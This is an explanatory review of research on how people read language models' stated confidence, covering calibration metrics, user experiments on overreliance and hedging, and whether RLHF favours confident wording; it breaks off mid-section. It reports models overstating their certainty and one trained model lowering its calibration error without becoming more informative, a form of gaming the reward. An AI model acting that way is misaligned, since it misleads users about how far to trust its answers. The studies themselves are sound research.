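# How people read a language model's confidence: calibration gaps and overreliance

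## What confidence means here and how it is measured

People ask language models about medicine, law, code and many other subjects. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so users have to decide which answers to accept and which to check. One of the few clues in the answer itself is how sure it sounds. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how people interpret that clue, and on whether it helps them catch a model's errors or makes them more likely to miss those errors.

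In this research, "confidence" refers to three quantities. Model confidence is the probability a model assigns internally to its answer being right, which users normally do not see. Expressed confidence is the certainty that the model's output states or implies through words, numbers or highlighting. Human confidence is the user's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The user then decides whether to accept, reject or check the answer.

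### From model confidence to a decision

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show how a user's confidence can differ from the model's. A model answering a question with four options favors C, with a confidence of 0.46. It then explains why C is right without mentioning that number. A user reads the explanation and puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the correct answer is A. At 0.95, the user has almost no reason to look the question up, though they would have had good reason to if they had seen the 0.46.

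The wording of 2024 models' answers normally did not reflect how confident the models were. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) found that five Gemini and GPT models, given an ordinary prompt, never hedged, even on questions where repeated attempts produced contradictory answers. Training may be part of the reason. Most commercial models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if raters like assured answers, RLHF may push models to report more confidence than they otherwise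 would.

Readers can miss a model's uncertainty even when the wording expresses it, because phrases like "very unlikely" are imprecise and because other features of the text, such as its length, also affect how convincing it seems.

Two sensible people can be equally confident in a model's answer but make different decisions about whether to use it. A user who thinks the model is probably right may still overrule it because they trust their own answer more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 on a five-point scale and in the model's at 3.41. Stakes and effort matter as well. Confidence of 80% may be plenty for a pub quiz but far too little for a drug dose.

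Researchers score users' decisions to accept or reject a model's answers by counting two kinds of error. Overreliance means accepting an answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The two trade off against each other. For example, a warning that makes users suspicious of every answer lowers overreliance but raises underreliance. A drop in overreliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many right answers the same users rejected.

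### Reading out model confidence

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take model confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. A language model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, a question with its options and retrieved the log-probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. They turned the scores for the letters back into probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one. With ℓ standing for a letter's log-probability, model confidence in option *i* is

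$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}$$

If the letters A to D get raw probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, model confidence in C is 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56.

Short free-text answers have no option letters to compare, so for trivia questions Steyvers and colleagues prompted GPT-4o twice. They first had it answer the question, then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "true", rescaled so that the probabilities of "true" and "false" sum to one. Yona and colleagues instead sampled 20 more answers to the same question and measured confidence as the share that did not contradict the original. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times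 is scored as fully confident.

These numbers are less solid than the phrase "internal probability" suggests. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so the two measurements differ in more than scale. Any comparison between what a model "knows" and what its users believe therefore depends on how the researchers measured the model's probability.

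Researchers cannot measure confidence from token probabilities for many commercial models, because the companies do not release them. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the written reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C reflects little except that sentence. In these cases, researchers ask the model for a number. This number is the model's expressed confidence, which may not match anything internal.

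### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the share of answers that turn out right: of the answers someone rates at 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers *n* in it:

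$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. ECE does not show the direction of the error, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE also varies somewhat with the choice of bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. One compares every right answer *i* with every wrong answer *j*, and gives a full point when the right one has the higher confidence *c* and half a point for a tie:

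$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If a user rates ten answers at 60% each and six are right, all ten fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. For the AUC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Every pair is a tie worth half a point, so the AUC is 12/24, or 0.5. Although the user is perfectly calibrated, these ratings don't help them decide which answers to check.

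A second user might rate the six right answers at 90% and the four wrong ones at 50%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, which is poor, but the AUC is 1. This user can catch errors far better than the first, because checking the four lowest-rated answers would find every mistake.

The first user's problem also occurs in models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for well-calibrated confidence statements. ECE fell during training, but AUC did not rise. The model kept using a handful of confidence values and shifted between them until its average confidence was about right. A developer could truthfully advertise such a model as better calibrated, but its users would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

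### How well models' stated confidence tracks accuracy

Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study, with the analysis plan fixed in advance, in which they asked eleven models to give their confidence as a number. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4). Six were chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

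The gap varies widely around that nine-point average. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o gave an average confidence of 86% but got 36% right. On school science questions, o3 stated 83% confidence and got 98% right. Difficulty depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the same logic puzzles and stated 98% confidence.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty and nothing else. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the hardest version, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the easiest version, they stated 80.5%, while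 the real figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does. Users can't correct for it by applying the same discount to every stated probability, and the overstatement is largest on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Memorization may explain some of this gap, because the life tables are public and several models' answers contained specific values from them. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no sign of memorization, and their ECEs were still only 0.040 and 0.063.

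These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions.

| Tested on ConfidenceBench | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 70.5% | 0.053 |
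| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested and by far the worst calibrated, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated.

Models still show large calibration errors on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions and reports calibration error from 0 to 100, using a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the test came out, models typically had errors above 80 and got under 10% of the questions right. The most accurate model now listed gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, and the second most accurate gets 46.5% with an error of 20. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had gotten wrong, which makes overconfidence very likely, so these figures describe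 performance on very hard questions rather than everyday use.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to the factual questions it fails to get right. The share is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such a low share is useful, but it doesn't measure how sure a user should be of the answers the model does give.

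### Belief, reliance and the final answer

Experiments with people measure belief, reliance, or the accuracy of the final answer. To measure belief, researchers show participants an answer and ask them to estimate the chance that it is right. They compute ECE and AUC from these estimates, often to see how much worse the scores are than those for the model's own confidence on the same answers. To measure reliance, they record whether participants accept the answer or turn to something else, and count overreliance and underreliance. To measure final accuracy, they check the answers participants settle on after getting the model's help.

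People can do well on one outcome and poorly on the next. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants' final answers matched the model's 82% of the time. Participants were fairly good at choosing when to depart from the model's answer, which was right on only 39% of the questions where they did so, compared with roughly half overall. But the answers they gave instead were right just 33% of the time, so departing from the model lowered their accuracy, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better.

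## Studies that ask people how likely an answer is to be right

In the main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants saw the question, the answer and, in most cases, an explanation written by the model. They never saw the probability the model assigned to its answer, so they had to judge its confidence from the text.

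Some participants read answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. Others read GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions, though the methods section lists the model as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version. Participants in the trivia group were told not to look anything up.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read default explanations. The researchers produced these by giving the model a question and the answer it had already chosen, then asking it to explain that answer.

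### The calibration and discrimination gaps

Participants' estimates were worse than model confidence on both calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) and discrimination (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing).

| Answers from | Model ECE | Human ECE | Model AUC | Human AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
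| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the two ECE columns. It is large for the exam questions, where participants gave high ratings to many wrong answers. For trivia it is only 0.024, even though GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident about its answers and participants were often overconfident about them. On a related measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and the participants 0.084.

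The discrimination gap is wide in all three rows. Model confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three times in four, while participants' confidence is higher for the right answer about three times in five. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but participants received very little of it.

People who thought they knew a subject were little better at judging whether answers about it were right. Among participants who read GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest. The two groups' ECEs were almost identical.

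### How much the choice of questions matters

Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers picked the questions. They wanted model confidence to be spread roughly evenly from low to high, which brought in more hard questions than a random draw would have. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions, PaLM2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%. A participant who knew roughly how accurate a model usually is could still have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

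The models' accuracy on the full question sets allows a rough check of these results. GPT-4o got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right. Someone who rated every answer at 85% would have an ECE of 0.22 on the selected questions, which is worse than the participants' 0.165, so the trivia result is weak evidence that people overrate the model on ordinary trivia. The exam results are much stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the full set and PaLM2 on 51%. Rating every answer at those percentages would give ECEs of only 0.08 and 0.01, compared with the participants' 0.264 and 0.291.

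This check doesn't rule out a broader version of the objection. Participants may have based their expectations on everyday chatbot use, where the questions are probably easier than those on a professional exam. If so, the size of the overestimate depends on how hard the questions are for the model, and these numbers can't be assumed to apply to a stronger model on the same questions. But recent models still fail about as often on harder material. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), eight models scored between 27.2% and 63.5% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. On average, the stated confidence of all eight exceeded their accuracy, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 59.6 points for the model with the largest gap.

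All of this affects the discrimination gap less, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. It can still depend on which questions are in the sample. Model AUC on the full sets was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o, so the selection lowered AUC for two of the three models and barely changed it for the third. The selection therefore did not create the gap by raising the models' AUC. Participants might also have done better on the full sets, but no one measured that.

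### What wording and length do to belief

The second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the explanations. The researchers prompted each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, at three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version was a statement of confidence alone, about nine words long, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

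The wording moved people's confidence in the intended direction for all three models. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording had an effect than if it had none.

People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only the bare phrase. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to model confidence, so "I am sure" appeared on weak answers as often as on strong ones. Still, if the reasons in long explanations had helped readers spot errors, the AUC should have been higher for long explanations than for the bare phrase.

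The explanations at the three levels of certainty also differed in content as well as tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was velocity. When told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 gave reasons for doubt, such as that the carts might be moving in different directions, and its short version ended by naming a different option as correct. A reader who lost confidence was responding to the incorrect physics as well as to the words "not sure". A third experiment, with 81 new participants, reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their default explanations in a more or less certain tone, and its results were similar.

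### Why people believe the explanations

Default explanations are one-sided because the model has already picked an answer when it starts explaining. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the model then produces text that fits that answer. They also point to RLHF, since human raters tend to prefer long explanations.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested one-sidedness directly. High-school graduates judged answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

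| Shown with the answer | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The data from Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, and participants who saw it were as accurate overall as those who saw both sides (both 60.4%). Participants who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, six points below the baseline. But each condition had only about 100 wrong answers to judge, so that difference could easily be chance.

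Some of people's excess belief in a model's answers may exist before they read them. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments in which participants watched another agent make choices and estimated how confident it was. In most of them, the agent picked which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants thought one agent was a person and the other a robot or computer program, but the experimenters generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way. Participants consistently credited the machine with more confidence. The effect was smaller when the task was to judge emotions, and a final experiment that manipulated beliefs about the agents' ability traced the effect to those beliefs.

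These participants rated how sure the agent seemed, not how likely it was to be right. Still, the result suggests that a plain answer from a chatbot may sound surer than the same words from a person.

### Matching the wording to model confidence

Since wording changes what people believe, a model could in principle use it to pass on its own probability. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how well that would work with a simple rule. With *p* standing for model confidence and two thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the matching wording is

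$$s(p)=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a model confidence of 0.46 matched the "not sure" explanation. The researchers kept the ratings of participants who had happened to read that version and dropped those of participants who had read "somewhat sure" or "sure". With the three wordings spread evenly over the questions, roughly a third of the ratings would remain.

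In the ratings that remained, human ECE was 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o, all better than with default explanations. AUC rose to 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689, which closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o, participants were better calibrated than the model.

This was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording tracked its confidence. Participants read "I am sure" on good and bad answers alike, so they had no reason to learn that the phrase meant anything. Users of a real system might come to rely on such phrases more, or might stop noticing them after many answers. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores, so the reported improvement is larger than a system with thresholds fixed in advance would achieve. But even averaged over every threshold setting they tried for GPT-3.5, the results (AUC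 0.649, ECE 0.203) were better than with default explanations (AUC 0.589, ECE 0.264).

Perfect wording can't give users more information than the model's confidence contains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the average AUC of model confidence in the literature at about 0.71. In a simulation at that level, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. A user who relied on such a signal to decide what to check would similarly have to spend a lot of time checking correct answers to catch most of the errors.

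The method also required prompting the model twice, first for an answer and its probability, then for an explanation worded to suit that probability. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a numerical confidence with each answer. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and converted that rate into the accuracy usually associated with it. They then trained each model to state this figure.

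On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy stayed about the same. The gains were smaller in fields outside the training data, such as medicine and law. These tests measured the models' stated numbers, not how well readers would use them.

### Why better beliefs did not produce better answers

In the exam experiments, participants rated the model's answer and then chose their own. When the researchers kept only the ratings with matching wording, calibration and discrimination improved, but participants' own answers were no more accurate.

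Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, so their doubts could affect few answers. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The correct answer was among the other three options in 61% of these cases, so picking one of the three at random would have been right about 20% of the time. Participants therefore knew something, but not enough to do better than the answers they rejected. For someone who doesn't know the subject, an answer with a 40% chance of being right can still be the best of four.

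Better discrimination is more useful to people who can look things up or ask an expert, because it helps them decide which answers to check. Participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's response, so the experiment could not measure this benefit.

### What people make of a confidence label

A product could also show confidence in an answer as a label or a percentage, but users would have to interpret what it refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. The team came from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, which has its own chatbot.

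Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each reading is. But the differences matter, because someone who thinks "85%" means the answer has already been checked has little reason to check it.

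Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common of the seven ways to check an answer that the survey listed. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Not asking for a rating may matter little, because the confidence numbers models state tend to be too high.

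In the team's experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, a high- or low-confidence label in one of two designs, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers showed both right and wrong answers with high and low confidence.

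Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, and answers shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator was unrelated to whether an answer was right, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, each explaining about 0.7% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The two did not interact, so there was no sign that people discounted high confidence when the answer was wrong. Even answers shown with low confidence were rated, on average, between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate".

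Across the whole experiment, the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.55, a little below the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found with default explanations.

The effect of expressed confidence looks much weaker in the screenshot experiment than in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, and differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Participants in the Steyvers experiments read 40 answers in varied wording and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure". Those in the screenshot experiment saw one answer, had nothing to compare it with, and did not have to act on it. Everyday use is somewhere in between, because people see many answers but models seldom vary how sure they sound.

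The choice of indicator mattered even less. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment percentages earned the lowest trust, slightly below plain labels (by 0.13 standard deviations). Once participants learned whether the answer was right, which made the indicator redundant, its type no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Correctness now made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

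The level of confidence still mattered for how much trust changed. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason for chatbots to err on the side of caution, because a confident mistake breaks an expectation that the indicator created. But high confidence had also tended to raise people's initial opinion of the chatbot, so the drop may have been larger partly because their trust started higher.

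## Studies of the wording models use and when people rely on it

A person who thinks an answer is probably right can still look it up before using it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined how models word their answers, ran a trivia game to see how wording affects whether people rely on an answer or look it up, and looked for a preference for confident wording in training data. They distinguished strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"), hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and plain statements, which contain neither ("It's Nouakchott").

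### How models word right and wrong answers

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. About 5% of answers contained a phrase of certainty or doubt when the prompt was ordinary, and about 65% did when the prompt asked for such phrases. Across all prompts other than the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained strengtheners (phrases of certainty) and 14% contained hedges (phrases of doubt).

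Of the answers with strengtheners such as "I'm certain", 47% were wrong, so readers who took them literally would often have been misled. The wording was still somewhat informative, because 68% of the hedged answers were wrong. The 47% figure is out of date because it depends on the models' accuracy, which has risen a great deal since 2023.

Newer models' wording is still a weak guide to their errors. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used a small model, trained on human ratings of how confident phrases sound, to convert the wording of answers into confidence scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, GPT-5's wording under an ordinary prompt had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4's had an AUC of 0.62. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised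 Claude Sonnet 4's AUC to 0.82 but GPT-5's only to 0.53. GPT-5's wording was more informative when the model reasoned for longer before answering.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted how often five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, hedged without being asked to. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Only 2.1% of wrong answers contained a word like "definitely", and most of the rest were plain or nearly plain statements.

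Half of the prompts in that study lacked a detail needed to answer them, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

A user could still learn what "probably" means from a particular model if that model used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such phrases consistently. They prompted 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge their answers to questions from 11 datasets. They measured each model's confidence by checking repeated answers for contradictions, much as Yona and colleagues did. They then averaged that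 confidence over every sentence containing a given phrase to find what the phrase means when that model uses it.

The phrases' meanings shifted from task to task. For GPT-5, the average confidence associated with a phrase predicted the model's confidence to within 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but only to within 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Different phrases also had similar averages.

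Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no hedge, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader who distinguishes carefully between "probably" and "I believe" is likely reading too much into the choice of phrase.

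### Which wordings people rely on

In the first version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure national capitals. Below each question, participants saw the beginning of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I think it's...", but never the answer. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

| Beginning of Marvin's reply | Participants who relied on it |
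|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

Each participant accounts for four percentage points here, so small differences between phrases mean little. The averages are more reliable. Participants relied on statements with strengtheners 89% of the time, plain statements 86% of the time, and statements with hedges 10% of the time.

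The result for plain statements matters most in practice because models usually answer with them. Judging by these figures, stopping a model from ever writing "I'm certain" would barely reduce how much people rely on it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and use plain statements only for answers they are confident about.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Participants knew little about the capitals and saw no answer, so they had almost nothing else to base their judgment on. When Warren and colleagues showed people complete chatbot answers, the confidence expressed in them changed people's ratings only slightly.

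### Learning from Marvin's mistakes

Three further versions of the game each had 25 new participants and ran for 50 rounds. Participants now saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether it was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners for every right answer and hedges for every wrong one. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version used strengtheners for five wrong answers, and the underconfident version used hedges for five right ones. All three versions were calibrated in the last 30 rounds.

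| Version | Right decisions, first 20 rounds | Right decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

People can use verbal confidence when it is perfectly informative. Participants in the calibrated version made the right decision 97% of the time over the whole game. By the last 30 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of the hedged ones.

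Whether participants in the overconfident version relied too much depends on the scoring. Relying on Marvin earned one point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, and looking the answer up scored zero. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, relying pays on average

$$p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

which is above zero whenever *p* is above 0.5.

In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, 66% of the answers with strengtheners were right. That matches ten right answers and five wrong ones, with the other five answers hedged and wrong. A participant who knew only the wording would do best to rely on only those 15 answers with strengtheners, scoring 10 − 5 = 5 points. They would decide correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, almost the same as the 76% that participants achieved.

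Zhou and colleagues call the participants overreliant because they relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners when only 66% were right. But matching those two percentages isn't a good goal, because someone who relied on a random two thirds of these answers would expect to score about 3.3 points, compared with 5 for relying on all of them.

Accepting a wrong answer, which is what overreliance usually means, is therefore not always a user's mistake. Under the best policy available to them, these participants would have accepted all five wrong answers with strengtheners. The wording was at fault, because the researchers had scripted it to mislead. Participants were slightly better at spotting those errors than the wording alone allowed. They relied on 73% of the wrong answers with strengtheners, compared with 81% of all answers with strengtheners.

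The verdict changes when checking is cheap. Looking something up earned nothing in the game, but in real life it often produces the right answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one costs 1, and checking always finds the right answer at a cost of *c*. Checking then pays 1 − *c*, so relying is better only if

$$2p-1>1-c,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>1-\tfrac{c}{2}$$

The game's scoring is equivalent to a checking penalty of *c* = 1. If the penalty is only 0.2, relying on an answer makes sense only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, so a user who accepts answers that are right two thirds of the time is making a mistake.

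### How long the damage lasts

After five confident errors, participants made the right decision only 86% of the time in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was perfectly informative again. After five unnecessary hedges, they recovered to 98%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form a view of a system early and find that view harder to correct after overconfidence than after underconfidence. They note that a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, which used numbers instead of words, also found lasting harm from overconfidence.

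The lasting harm in the trivia game seems to have been mostly underreliance. In the last 30 rounds, participants could go wrong only by looking up an answer that contained a strengthener or by relying on a hedged one. They relied on hedged answers about 9% of the time in this version of the game. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, it would account for around a third of the errors there. The other errors would come from participants looking up right answers that they no longer trusted.

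Zhou and colleagues also suggest that Marvin's false certainty made people take hedges less seriously. They report that reliance on hedged answers was 3% in the first version of the game and 9% in this one. But their detailed results give 9.5% for the first version, so there may have been no change.

The scoring may explain part of the difference in recovery. In the underconfident version, a participant who relied on strengtheners and looked up hedged answers missed chances to gain points but never lost any. In the overconfident version, a participant following the same rule lost a point five times. Participants in the underconfident version therefore had no reason to abandon a good rule and would still be following it in the last 30 rounds.

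The samples were also small. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which may have removed some of the people Marvin misled most. Participants' pay did not depend on their score. Marvin's replies came from templates, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used real model outputs. Each wrong answer was the country's largest city other than the capital. The 12-point difference is a good reason to test for lasting effects with real models, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how large those effects are.

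### Whether training data favors confident wording

Zhou and colleagues examined whether RLHF, which trains models on human ratings, makes them hedge less. They compared three versions of GPT-3. The original and a version trained on example responses produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the one trained with RLHF did the reverse. The LLaMA-2 models changed similarly between the original and fully trained versions.

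They then tested an open reward model, the kind of model that predicts human ratings during RLHF, on replies to questions about capitals. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Such models usually convert a difference in scores *d* into a predicted probability that raters will prefer the higher-scoring text:

$$P(\text{preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

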